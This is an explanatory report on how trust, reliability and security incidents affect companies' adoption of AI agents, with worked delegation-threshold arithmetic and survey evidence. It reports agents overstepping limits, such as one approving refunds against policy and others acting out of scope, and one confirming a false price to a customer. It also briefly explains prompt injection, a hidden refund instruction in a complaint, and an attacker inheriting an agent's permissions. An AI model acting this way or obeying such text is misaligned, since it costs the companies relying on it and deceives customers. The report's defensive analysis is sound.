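# Trust and the enterprise adoption of AI agents: how security incidents and reliability affect what companies buy, and whether safety pays

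## What trust, reliability and adoption mean when companies buy AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions such as editing files, sending messages or changing a database. Companies that buy agents have to decide what to let them do, usually before seeing much evidence of how the agents will behave in the companies' own systems.

A retailer might consider letting an AI agent issue refunds by itself. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced a product that does this on 30 November 2026. Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now*, described how the agent verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived, generates a return address and refunds the money. It hands over to a person only if the sum exceeds a limit that the retailer has approved in advance, or if the case needs human judgment.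 The retailer's main decision is therefore how high to set the limit. A $20 limit would make the agent a convenience for small complaints, but a $2,000 limit would let software that the retailer did not write and cannot fully inspect pay out much larger sums.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The retailer sets the limit partly according to how far it trusts the agent. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something important to it, and accepts the risk whether or not it can monitor or control the other. For a company buying an agent, trust is the willingness to risk a loss by relying on a product it cannot fully check.

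Mayer and colleagues were careful to keep this willingness apart from conduct that merely looks trusting. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal, or because there is nobody else to work with. Companies can do the same with software. Suppose the retailer sets the limit at $20, caps the day's total and has a clerk go through every payment the next morning. It has bought the agent and uses it all day, and it has hardly trusted it at all. (This is why nobody can read trust straight off sales figures.)

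Predictability isn't the same as trust either. Their example is a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. People know how he will react, so they are less willing to tell him bad news. Similarly, an agent that grants every refund request is predictable, but a company wouldn't trust it to handle refunds.

Trustworthiness is how much the retailer can in fact rely on the agent, whatever the retailer believes. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as a subjective relationship and trustworthiness as an objective measure. Mayer and colleagues traced people's judgments of trustworthiness to three qualities: ability, benevolence (wishing the other party well, apart from any profit in it) and integrity (keeping to principles that the other party accepts). Ability varies by task, so an agent that looks up orders without error may be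 bad at spotting fraudulent claims. Benevolence and integrity fit software badly, because the model describes one person trusting another and assumes that the trusted party seems to act with a will of its own. They fit the agent's seller better. For example, a buyer has good reason to ask whether the seller has the integrity to disclose a flaw that it could have kept quiet.

Trust in a system can also be too high or too low. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people come to rely on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machinery. It calls trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. Overtrust contributed to the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course. Distrust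 led operators in some paper mills to reject automated controllers that could have helped them. A buyer's trust can be low and still be calibrated, so a $20 limit on a poor agent may be just as well calibrated as a $2,000 limit on an excellent one.

In a more recent case from customer service, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish payments company Klarna, had said that AI could already do all the jobs that people do. By May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, he was saying that Klarna had given too much weight to cost in organising its customer service and had ended up with lower quality. This looks like overtrust, though his explanation suggests that cost mattered at least as much as belief in the software. Lee and See would separate these two explanations, because they treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They note that other things, such as workload or the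 effort of switching the automation on, also affect whether people rely on a machine.

Buyers may also fail to tell one agent from another. Lee and See use the term "poor resolution" for cases where large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. A seller whose agent is much better than its rivals' gains little from that advantage when buyers judge agents this way.

### Reliability, security and safety

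Reliability is how consistently and predictably an agent does its task under ordinary conditions, and how bad its failures are, so average accuracy is only part of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, describes a failure that involved no attack. A customer of Who Gives A Crap, a toilet-paper company, had been paying $66 for 48 rolls and received an email announcing a new price of $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typo for 48. When the customer questioned the increase, the company's AI agent confirmed it, and the company suspended the agent.

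Digital Today relayed a case from Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice president, that should worry the retailer with the refund decision more. A customer-service agent ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself. At a beverage maker, an AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, leaving the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus units. Noe Ramos, an executive at the software company Agiloft, said in the same article that autonomous systems sometimes fail quietly and at scale. A 1% failure rate, which CX Today's *AI Reliability Debt* notes sounds harmless, means 10,000 mishandled cases in every million.

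Security concerns attackers and unauthorised access. One example is "BodySnatcher", a flaw in software from ServiceNow, which companies use to run internal services. According to CX Today, a careless integration let attackers impersonate a user with only an email address. The flaw no longer exists, but small mistakes in permissions become much more serious when software can take actions.

Prompt injection is an attack in which text that an agent reads, such as an email, contains instructions that the agent follows. A dishonest customer might hide a line in a complaint telling the agent to refund the whole order, and a vulnerable agent would treat that line as a command from its owner.

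Reliability and security overlap. If an agent deletes customer records that it had no authority to touch, the company has suffered a security incident, even if the cause was a fault and not an attack. Safety is the broadest term and covers harm in general, whatever causes it and whoever bears it. Who bears the harm matters commercially. When a retailer's agent issues a wrong refund, the retailer loses the money. If criminals use a developer's model to break into a hospital's network, the patients suffer. Economists call the patients' harm external because neither the seller nor the buyer of the model bears it.

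### Why an agent raises the stakes

Chatbots have cost companies money too. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could book a flight after his grandmother's death and claim part of the fare back within 90 days. The airline's policy ruled out refunds on travel already booked, but it still had to pay, as Tom's Guide recounts in *Air Canada tried to claim it wasn't responsible*. The chatbot could not issue the refund itself, so the customer had to ask for the money, and the airline could review and contest the request.

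An agent with authority to pay would have paid. Agents hold credentials, the passwords and access keys that let software into a company's payment or customer systems, so their mistakes take effect there directly. They also act quickly, so an agent that misreads the refund policy can repeat the mistake in thousands of cases before a manager sees the week's figures. The retailer may recover a mistaken refund if the customer cooperates, but it can't unsend an email or take back data that a stranger has copied. After the coding tool Cursor's support bot gave customers unfounded answers, Fortune reported experts' warnings that the consequences could be far worse as companies adopted autonomous agents.

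How much harm an agent's mistake does depends a great deal on who checks the work. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent writing a patch, a small repair to a program's code. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the main requirements are that it be correct and fit the surrounding code, and the developer will catch it if it fails either one. If the agent commits the same patch without review, correctness still matters, but the severity of a failure matters more, because nobody will notice a subtly wrong patch until it fails in live use. Consistency also matters, because the same agent will make the next decision unsupervised.

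An agent that drafts refunds for a clerk to approve can be wrong fairly often and still save the clerk time. If the same agent issues refunds without approval, it might lose the retailer more than it saves. The retailer therefore needs different evidence for the two uses. The delegation threshold, the success rate above which handing over the task saves more than it loses, also differs between them.

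### Breadth, depth and the stages of a purchase

Statistics on adoption often mix two quantities, breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of companies or employees that use AI at all. Depth is how much important work a company gives to AI, and how much of that work runs without human approval. A survey of breadth counts a retailer that lets an AI agent issue refunds of up to $20 without approval the same as one that sets the limit at $2,000.

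*Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) cites figures from ActivTrak, a workforce-analytics company that tracked more than 120,000 workers. About 82% of those who used AI kept using it from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% made it a consistent part of their workflow. In another ActivTrak analysis, 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools. These figures measure employees' own use of AI tools, so they could miss work that agents do without human approval, such as paying refunds overnight.

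A large company usually expands its use of an agent in stages. It starts with a pilot, a trial in which the agent handles a small number of cases, perhaps proposing refunds that staff then issue. In the security review that follows, the company's security staff ask which systems the agent can enter and with whose credentials, and whether they could reconstruct afterwards what it did. The advice to companies in *Developments in Accountable AI*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, suggests that security staff should look for senior review of AI-suggested changes that affect revenue or compliance, defences against prompt injection, and a way to roll back what the agents have done.

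Lawyers look at the contract, above all at who pays when the agent errs, and at the rules that apply to the business. Those rules can alter the plan. From 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), businesses must try to put a California customer who is stuck with a chatbot through to a person within 15 minutes, or call back. A retailer that meant to run its support line on agents alone will have to find some people. Only after these reviews does the agent go into production, meaning live use with real customers and real money, often under a low limit that the company can raise later. (The order varies, and in a small firm one person may do all of it in an afternoon.)

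Companies abandon many AI projects. Young cites S&P Global's finding that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives rose from 17% to 42% in one year. The research firm Gartner predicted in 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, though Young points out that it did not show how it reached that number. Gartner's reasons were rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls, and only the last has much to do with trust. Young blames organisational problems such as poor fit with existing workflows and missing skills. A stalled pilot is therefore weak evidence about whether a company trusts agents, as is a completed sale.

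### The two disputes

People disagree about whether trust determines how quickly companies adopt agents. Some think companies deepen their use of agents about as fast as they come to trust them. A retailer, for example, would raise its agent's refund limit as the agent proved reliable and cut it after a bad incident. Others think competition, cost and employees' enthusiasm push companies to adopt agents before they have good grounds for trust, which may come later or not at all. Both views may be partly right, since companies might well buy agents they don't much trust and still refuse to let them spend large sums.

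The other dispute is whether any of this makes safety investment profitable for AI developers. Safety investment means the spending, delays or product limits a developer accepts to make its AI less likely to cause harm. If distrust keeps refund limits low, a developer that makes its agent more trustworthy, and can prove it to buyers, should win more of their work. But if companies buy regardless, the developer has spent money that its rivals saved. Even buyers who care about trust will pay mainly for the safety that protects them. The retailer has a strong reason to want an agent that rejects a forged receipt, but much less reason to pay for one that criminals can't use to attack a hospital.

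## The view that trust sets the pace of adoption

People who think trust sets the pace of adoption mostly accept that companies are buying AI agents quickly. They think distrust is now the main thing limiting how deeply companies adopt them.

### The case in its holders' words

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) calls trust "the enabler of scale". The consulting firm argues that companies need better controls before they hand over important work to agents. It believes companies can experiment well enough but lack "confidence in their ability to safely deploy autonomous systems at scale".

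Six government cybersecurity agencies, which don't sell agents, advise companies to behave roughly as this view expects. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the advice on 1 May. The other five are the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the six agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Organisations should give an agent few permissions at first, add more in steps, and withdraw them if the agent fails. A person should approve any action that would be hard to reverse or where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the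 Australian agency has since applied the same rule to agents in cyber defence, whose autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance mature.

The agencies illustrate the danger with an invented company that lets an agent approve purchases. To save trouble, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at the start. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's permissions, including the ability to alter contracts and approve payments. The company is slow to notice because the attacker's actions look like the trusted agent's normal work in the logs.

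This is advice, so it isn't evidence of what companies do. It may still slow adoption, because a security chief who went against six national agencies would find an incident hard to explain.

Researchers who hold this view add that trust in agents comes slowly because companies find them hard to constrain and audit. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes organisations as reluctant to give broad autonomy to systems "whose behavior they cannot predict, constrain, or audit". Sure (2026), in *CAGE-1*, points out that an agent can complete a task and still be unfit for live use, because it used data it had no right to see or acted on the wrong person's authority. If a finance agent prepares a $75,000 payment, for example, the company needs to know that the money can't leave before someone with authority approves it, and a benchmark score doesn't show that. Sure's report is one person's argument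 and has no data on companies' behaviour. Auditing is hard partly because the same prompt can lead an agent to different actions on different days, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note. An agent's logs can also be so long and repetitive that useful signals get lost.

Interviews give this argument some support. In *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. Seven companies had nothing beyond AI assistants in production. Four gave agents bounded tasks such as reviewing code or analysing faults, and one ran several agents together. Four of the 12 had experiments that went further than what they used in production.

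One of those four, in a safety-regulated industry, had built a group of agents that broke down malfunction scenarios, rated their severity and drew up a table of requirements. Safety work in that industry requires documented limits on how a tool behaves, and nobody could supply them for a system whose output varies from run to run. One participant said, "You need to know what are the bugs or the weaknesses in that tool". All the companies that gave agents bounded tasks had a person check the results, and Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues describe this person as both the trusted gate and the bottleneck.

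Some of the problems the practitioners described were about product quality and had little to do with trust, though. Their agents often lacked internal documents or did badly on proprietary code. The sample is also small, and companies in the research partnership paid for part of the work.

A study of Google's own AI agent, conducted inside the company, comes closer to the view's central claim. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people from 11 teams that had the agent in their group chats and shared documents, where it could schedule meetings or file bug reports unasked. The users felt that the agent should earn its autonomy step by step. They were employees, not buyers, but they described the same gradual extension of permissions that the security agencies recommend.

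### The delegation threshold

A company could behave in this way without any special feeling about AI, just by working out what an agent's mistakes would cost. Say that an agent succeeds at a task with probability p. A success is worth V to the company, a failure costs it L, and each run of the agent costs c. If nobody checks the work, a run is worth on average

pV − (1 − p)L − c.

Now add a reviewer, who costs m per run and catches a share d of the failures before they do harm. Only the failures that slip through cost the company L, so a run is worth

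pV − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c − m.

Take a task where a success is worth $50, a failure costs $500 and a run costs $2. Review costs $15 and catches 90% of failures. The first formula then comes to 550p − 502 dollars, and the second to 100p − 67. If the agent succeeds less than 67% of the time, both are negative and the company shouldn't use it. From 67% to about 96.7% the agent pays, and it pays best with a reviewer. Above 96.7% the company does better to let it act alone. (An unreviewed agent starts to make money at about 91.3%, but up to 96.7% it makes less than a reviewed one.)

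Review prevents an average loss of (1 − p)dL per run and costs m. The agent therefore reaches the upper threshold, where review stops being worthwhile, when its failure rate, 1 − p, falls to m/dL. Here that is 15/450, or 3.3%. The threshold depends on the cost of a failure, the cost of the reviewer and the share of failures the reviewer catches, so once the agent is worth using, the task's value, V, doesn't affect whether to check its work.

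In this more exact form of the view, an agent could improve from 70% to 96% and the company would still have a person checking every run. The agent would save more money as it improved, but its autonomy wouldn't change until it passed 96.7%, and then it would change all at once.

Next, suppose the company hears that a competitor's agent has exposed customer records, and raises its estimate of what a failure would cost from $500 to $2,000. Its own agent has not changed. The figures below are for an agent that succeeds 98% of the time.

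| Believed cost of a failure | Worth using, with review, from | Better left alone from | Value per run, alone | Value per run, reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 67% | 96.7% | $37 | $31 |
| $2,000 | 86.8% | 99.2% | $7 | $28 |

Before the news, the company let the agent act alone and made $37 a run. Afterwards it keeps the agent but brings back the reviewer, because it now makes $28 a run with review and $7 without. A count of companies using agents would not show this change. For the company to let the agent act alone again, the agent's failure rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.8%.

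A weaker agent, one that succeeds 80% of the time, was worth $13 a run with review but loses $17 a run after the news, so the company drops it. If buyers reason like this, makers of poor agents lose their customers after an incident anywhere in the industry, while makers of good agents keep theirs but see their agents given less autonomy.

Cheap failures have the opposite effect. If a failure cost only $20, with everything else as in the first example, review would never be worth its cost, and an agent that succeeded a third of the time would be worth running without review. The retailer can therefore let its refund agent pay out small sums without trusting it much. Starting with low-risk tasks, as the security agencies advise, likewise keeps L small while p is uncertain.

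### Where the arithmetic gets harder

In a real company, one mistake can lead to others. An agent that misreads a customer's account may base later decisions on the misreading. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) builds this into a similar model, in which the expected harm from each unreviewed action rises with the share of actions left unreviewed. Under that assumption, a company often does best to review some actions but not all. In the paper's examples, it should leave 78% of actions unreviewed when the harm from one is a third of the cost of reviewing it, but only 8% when the harm is four-fifths of that cost. If the harm exceeds the cost, it should review everything. The model is conceptual, and the paper doesn't estimate it from companies' records.

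The person who checks the agent's work may also have different interests from the company. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses whether to do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it unchecked. The worker bears the effort of checking but may bear little of the loss from a mistake. In the example above, an employee who bore only $100 of a $500 loss but the full $15 cost of review would stop checking once the agent's reliability passed about 83%, while the company would want checks up to 96.7%. Huang and colleagues also show that the switch tends to be abrupt, so a small difference in someone's skill at spotting errors can decide whether that person checks at all. A company's written policy may therefore require much more review than its staff do.

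The biggest difficulty for this view is the cost of checking agents' work. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) proposes that companies will adopt agents less readily where checking is expensive, because agents make work cheaper to produce but not necessarily cheaper to defend. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) agrees that checking is the bottleneck for safe use but predicts that, as automation gets cheaper, companies will instead deploy agents without checking them and let hidden risks build up.

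Both can be right, for different agents. If the cost of review in the first example rises from $15 to $45, review is no longer worth its cost at any success rate. The company stops using an agent that succeeds 85% of the time, which was worth using only with a reviewer. It also stops checking the work of an agent that succeeds 94% of the time and lets it act alone. The success rate required for acting alone has dropped from 96.7% to 91.3%, although nobody trusts the agent any more than before. So a company that lets an agent work unsupervised may have come to trust it, or may have found that supervision costs too much.

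### The value of waiting

The delegation threshold applies to each run separately, so a company that finds it was wrong about an agent can stop using it. But stopping can't undo some losses, such as leaked records or the money spent connecting the agent to the company's systems. If better information is coming, waiting can therefore be the better choice even when going ahead now has a positive expected value.

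For example, connecting an agent to a billing system might cost $100,000 that the company can't get back. The agent is equally likely to prove reliable and earn $300,000 or to leak customer records and cost another $60,000. Going ahead now is worth $20,000 on average (half of $300,000, minus half of $60,000, minus the $100,000). If the company instead waited a year while others tried the agent, it would give up $60,000 of the possible earnings. Assuming it knew by then whether the agent was reliable, it would go ahead only if it was. Waiting would therefore be worth $70,000 on average (half of the $140,000 left after subtracting the $100,000 from $240,000 in earnings). That is $50,000 more than going ahead now, even though going ahead now is also profitable on average.

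This gives evidence about safety a price. If an audit could settle the question today, the company could expect half of $300,000 − $100,000, which is $100,000. It should therefore pay up to $30,000 for the audit instead of waiting for free information. (The audit would have to be one that the company could believe.)

Economists have applied this reasoning, called real options, to factories and oil fields since the 1980s. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), Tewari, a venture investor, applies it to companies choosing whether to deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. More uncertainty about how good AI will become makes waiting and piloting more valuable, because a company that has held back can deploy if AI turns out well and not deploy if it doesn't. The uncertainty doesn't change the value of deploying now, as long as the average expectation stays the same. A pilot is better than waiting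 if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Under some conditions, a company should pilot early and commit late, as many appear to be doing.

However, a company might trust today's agents completely and still delay buying one. The uncertainty in Tewari's model is about how good future AI will be. If a company expects much better models next year, and the system it installs today would capture little of the improvement, faster progress can give it a reason to wait. Tewari cites a study by Gandhi and colleagues, who found that companies whose staff were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after the public launch of a popular AI assistant in late 2022. They attribute this to uncertainty and the option to wait. Their finding suggests that AI can make companies hesitate, but it doesn't show whether the companies feared harm or were waiting for something better.

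The model also leaves out competition. A company that waits for evidence may lose customers to a rival that didn't wait. And if every company waits for the others to try an agent first, none of them will get the evidence.

### What executives tell surveyors

Most of the direct evidence for the view comes from surveys of executives about what is holding back adoption. McKinsey surveyed people at about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026, and nearly two-thirds named security and risk as the top barrier to fully scaling agents, well ahead of regulatory uncertainty and technical limitations. However, McKinsey sells advice on the problem, and it chose respondents who were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment. People who work on risk are likely to think of it first.

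Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in Fortune that only 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes by themselves. Another 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or less central work. Those answers look very much like a low delegation threshold for small jobs and a high one for important jobs. But only 31% cited cybersecurity and privacy as a challenge, about half of McKinsey's share, while 23% cited the quality of the output and 22% cited unready business processes. The difference from McKinsey's figure may come from the wording, the date or the people asked.

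Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services sponsored that survey. Workato stands to gain from the finding that companies are turning to "enterprise orchestration", a governed layer that connects their systems and data to agents. Amazon's interest is less clear. It sells agents, including the refund agent, and has little reason to advertise that 6% of companies trust them, which makes the low figure a little more believable. The survey is 17 months old, and agents have improved a great deal since.

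The largest of the three is AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), for which Osterman Research surveyed 750 people responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes. It found that 86% of organisations had delayed their agents and that the average delay was 5.92 months. AvePoint sells data-governance software, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that companies need more governance. The respondents were split about evenly among healthcare, financial services and government, where mistakes with data are especially harmful, so a broader sample might have reported shorter delays.

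The wording of the question about delays is a bigger problem than the sponsor. Organisations were asked how long they had delayed because of data security or data management issues, so the answers can't show that those issues were the main cause. A company that delayed its agents for six months for lack of budget might have reported no such delay, or might have remembered that security staff had also raised concerns and reported the six months.

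Stated reasons are weak evidence of cause even when the survey question is fair. An executive who has stopped a disappointing project may find it easier to blame security than to admit that the agent saved no money. Others may sincerely name security because it was the last obstacle they met, even though the project would have met others later. McKinsey found that companies spending $25 million or more on responsible AI were far more likely to report material benefits, but this is also weak evidence of cause. Only a large company can spend that much, and large companies may get more out of AI for other reasons.

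Surveys also disagree about how common incidents are, which should be easier to establish than motives. About 8% of organisations in McKinsey's survey reported an AI-related incident, while 88.4% in AvePoint's reported at least one security breach due to agents in the past 12 months. Someone could therefore cite a survey to argue either that incidents are rare or that they are everywhere. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions, since AvePoint's list of possible breaches included logs too poor to support an investigation and data that an agent had improperly kept.

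Press coverage tends to omit these details. Sivesind (2026), in *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says*, presented AvePoint's results as proof of a "crisis of trust infrastructure" and asked six outside experts to comment, all of whom worked for companies that sell security products.

Buyers' answers about what they want may be more informative than their answers about why they are slow, since they don't have to diagnose their own company. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance, in which 80.2% rated safeguards that automatically block an agent when it breaks policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% rated audit trails that way. An automatic block catches some failures without adding a reviewer's wages, so it makes a cautious company more willing to use an agent that is no more reliable than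 before. In AvePoint's survey, the most common response to security concerns about agents was to add human controls, which 54.8% of organisations had done, as we would expect from the worked example.

Some figures in the same surveys fit the view poorly. In the Harvard survey, 72% thought the benefits of agents outweighed the risks, and 86% expected investment to rise within two years. AvePoint's respondents estimated that 46.9% of employees already relied on agents at least weekly. Proponents can reply that their claim is about unsupervised work, while spending and weekly use measure how widely agents are adopted.

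AvePoint's figures on delay are harder to reconcile with the view that trust sets the pace. Organisations had delayed agents by 5.92 months on average, and generative AI assistants, which mostly write and summarise, by 5.88. If companies had mainly feared what an agent might do on its own, they should have delayed agents noticeably longer than assistants. AvePoint attributes the delays to poorly organised data and weak controls over who could see it, so many companies may have distrusted their own data management more than the agents.

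## The view that companies adopt AI before they trust it

AI adoption grew quickly over the past year, even though few executives in the Harvard survey trusted agents with core work and most organisations in several other surveys had already had trouble with an agent. People who think adoption comes first conclude from this that companies don't have to trust AI before they adopt it.

### How quickly use has grown

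Official surveys and payment records both show AI use growing fast, although they count different things as use. The US Census Bureau surveys employers every two weeks, and *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the healthcare consultancy Kent Applied, collects the results. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveys businesses with at least ten employees. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) describes the UK government's latest survey, which consisted of 3,503 telephone interviews, and *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports its main result. The Ramp AI Index uses payment records from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and spending software. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), by Ramp's lead economist, gives the share of Ramp's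 business customers that pay for AI.

| Source | Latest share of businesses | Change | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) | From 17.3% in November 2025 | AI in any business function in the past two weeks |
| Eurostat | 20% (2025) | From 8% in 2023 | At least one AI technology from a list |
| UK government | 32% (January to April 2026) | From 16% a year earlier | At least one AI technology |
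| Ramp AI Index | 56.8% (October 2026) | Up 1 point in a month | A payment for an AI product or service that month |

The measured level of adoption depends heavily on the wording of the question. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. The Bureau then asked about "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to about 18%. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* explains that some businesses had thought the old question didn't apply to them because they didn't see themselves as producers of goods or services. In October 2026, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI because of an executive order, according to Willison (2026),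 in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The figure slipped from 24.6% to 24.2% and then rose to 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

Growth measured with the same survey wording is better evidence. Between November 2025 and early October 2026, the Census figure rose from 17.3% to 24.6%, an increase of about two-fifths. Among companies with at least 250 employees, Willison's averages of six surveys rose from around 30% in February to 40.7% in October. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of businesses responded in the winter of 2025–26. The level could therefore be too high if keen users of AI were more likely to answer, but the trend would be distorted only if the difference between responders and non-responders changed.

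The Ramp figure is higher partly because its customers aren't a representative sample of businesses. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, adds that payment data don't show whether anyone used a product and don't capture the use of free tools. Tedeschi (2026), in *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*, measured payments to AI businesses through Stripe, a payments company, and found that their combined revenue rose 103% in the year to 8 November 2026. The median AI business grew 41%.

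### Why non-users hold back

Companies that stay away from AI seem to do so more because they see no use for it than because they distrust it. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses with no plans to use AI for their reasons, and let them pick several. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports the answers for North Carolina, which tracks the national average closely on the survey's main measures. About 63% of these non-users said AI wasn't applicable to their business. Roughly 22% cited a lack of knowledge, and about as many cited concerns about privacy or security. Fewer cited cost (7%) or a lack of skilled workers (6%).

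Fifty-six percent of the state's businesses had no plans to use AI. As a share of all the state's businesses, about 12% had no plans and named privacy or security as a reason, and about 36% had no plans and saw no use for AI.

Official UK data are similar. *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026) analyses a regular business survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The Next Web reported that 41% of businesses in the survey saw no barriers to adoption. The outlet interpreted the findings to mean that businesses lacked internal data and a clear view of their own operations more than they feared AI. In Canada, 52.7% of businesses still had no plans to use AI, although planned use had more than doubled since 2024, according to *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026).

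Commercial surveys of small firms rank trust higher. Mousicos (2026), in *Data Security and Lack of Trust Among Top AI Concerns*, reported that 82% of small-business owners had met barriers to investing in AI. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* covers a survey of 1,320 small UK firms and names cost, skills and trust as the obstacles. These results may not conflict with the official ones. A plumber who sees no use for AI has no reason to think about data leaks, but an owner about to connect an AI tool to customer records does. Security could therefore matter a good deal to what a business does after it tries AI, even if it has little effect on whether the business tries it.

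### How common incidents are

The claim that companies adopt despite incidents rests mostly on three surveys from 2026. In April the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reported that 65% of organisations had experienced at least one incident related to AI agents in the past year. Token Security, which sells tools for controlling what agents and other software can access, commissioned that survey. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covered a September report by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) for Cequence Security, based on a survey of 202 technology and security leaders. *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (Kelly, 2026) reported an October ServiceNow poll of cybersecurity leaders, which found that 88% of UK firms had experienced an agent-related security incident in the past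 year. All three sponsors sell software to companies that worry about such incidents.

Incident rates depend heavily on how a survey defines an incident. In the EMA survey, agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the enterprises, but only 29% reported a measurable impact on the organisation. Out-of-scope actions can range from opening an unneeded folder to emailing it to a stranger. Other surveys also count close calls. *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), from Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access, reports that 58% of executives said their organisation had had an AI-related security incident "or a close call".

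Counting companies with at least one incident also raises the figure. Suppose each agent has a 2% chance of a minor incident in a year, independently of the others. A company with five agents then has about a 10% chance of at least one incident, and a company with 50 has about a 64% chance. Large adopters will report more incidents than small ones even if their agents are no worse. A survey could therefore find that incidents and adoption are correlated even if every incident made the company more cautious.

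Loose definitions of "incident" weaken the argument that companies adopt agents regardless of incidents, because nobody would expect a company to stop using agents because one opened a folder it shouldn't have. But some incidents were more serious. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 61% cited exposed data as a consequence and 43% cited disrupted operations.

### How adoption can come before trust

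Competition can make a company adopt an agent when it would rather wait for proof that the agent is reliable. In the earlier example of the billing system, waiting a year was worth $50,000 more than adopting at once. If waiting would also lose the company more than $50,000 of business to a faster rival, it should adopt now, even though it is no surer that the agent is reliable. Adoption figures can't show how often this happens, because they don't separate companies that adopted out of fear of their rivals from those that adopted because the agent worked.

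Employees can also adopt AI tools before their employer approves them, which is known as shadow AI. Okta's March 2026 survey covered 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers in seven countries. Among the workers, 52% had used AI tools for work without approval, and 24% did so regularly. The share who had used unapproved tools was 67% in the US, 32% in Germany and 31% in France. All the workers surveyed had used AI at work in the previous three months, so the share among employees in general is probably lower.

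Employees who used unapproved tools gave reasons that had little to do with trust. 80% said it was easier to use their own accounts, 78% said their team already did it, and 57% said approval was too slow or difficult. Only 6% hadn't known that they needed approval. Meanwhile, 90% of executives were confident that they could see which AI tools their organisation was using. A Cloud Security Alliance survey found the same mismatch with agents: 68% of organisations were highly confident that they could see their agents, but 82% had discovered in the past year agents that they hadn't known about.

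The Census data suggest a smaller gap between firms' use of AI and their workers' use of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that about 18% of US firms used AI in a business function in the winter of 2025–26, and that workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) gives both that 18% and the 41% of workers who used generative AI at work in November 2025. Comparing these two numbers, as people sometimes do, exaggerates shadow AI, because large companies use AI more, and a company with 10,000 employees counts once among firms and 10,000 times among workers.

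Shadow AI also lets workers benefit from risks that fall mostly on others. Of the workers who used unapproved tools, 45% had shared HR information with AI tools and more than 20% had shared passwords or other login details. The worker saves time, but if the data leak, the employer and the colleagues in those HR files bear most of the loss. In the first example of the delegation threshold, the company should use an unchecked agent only if it succeeds at least 91.3% of the time. An employee who gained the full $50 from a success but bore only $100 of the $500 loss from a failure would use it at any success rate of 68% or higher. Between those two rates, the employee benefits from using the agent at the company's expense.

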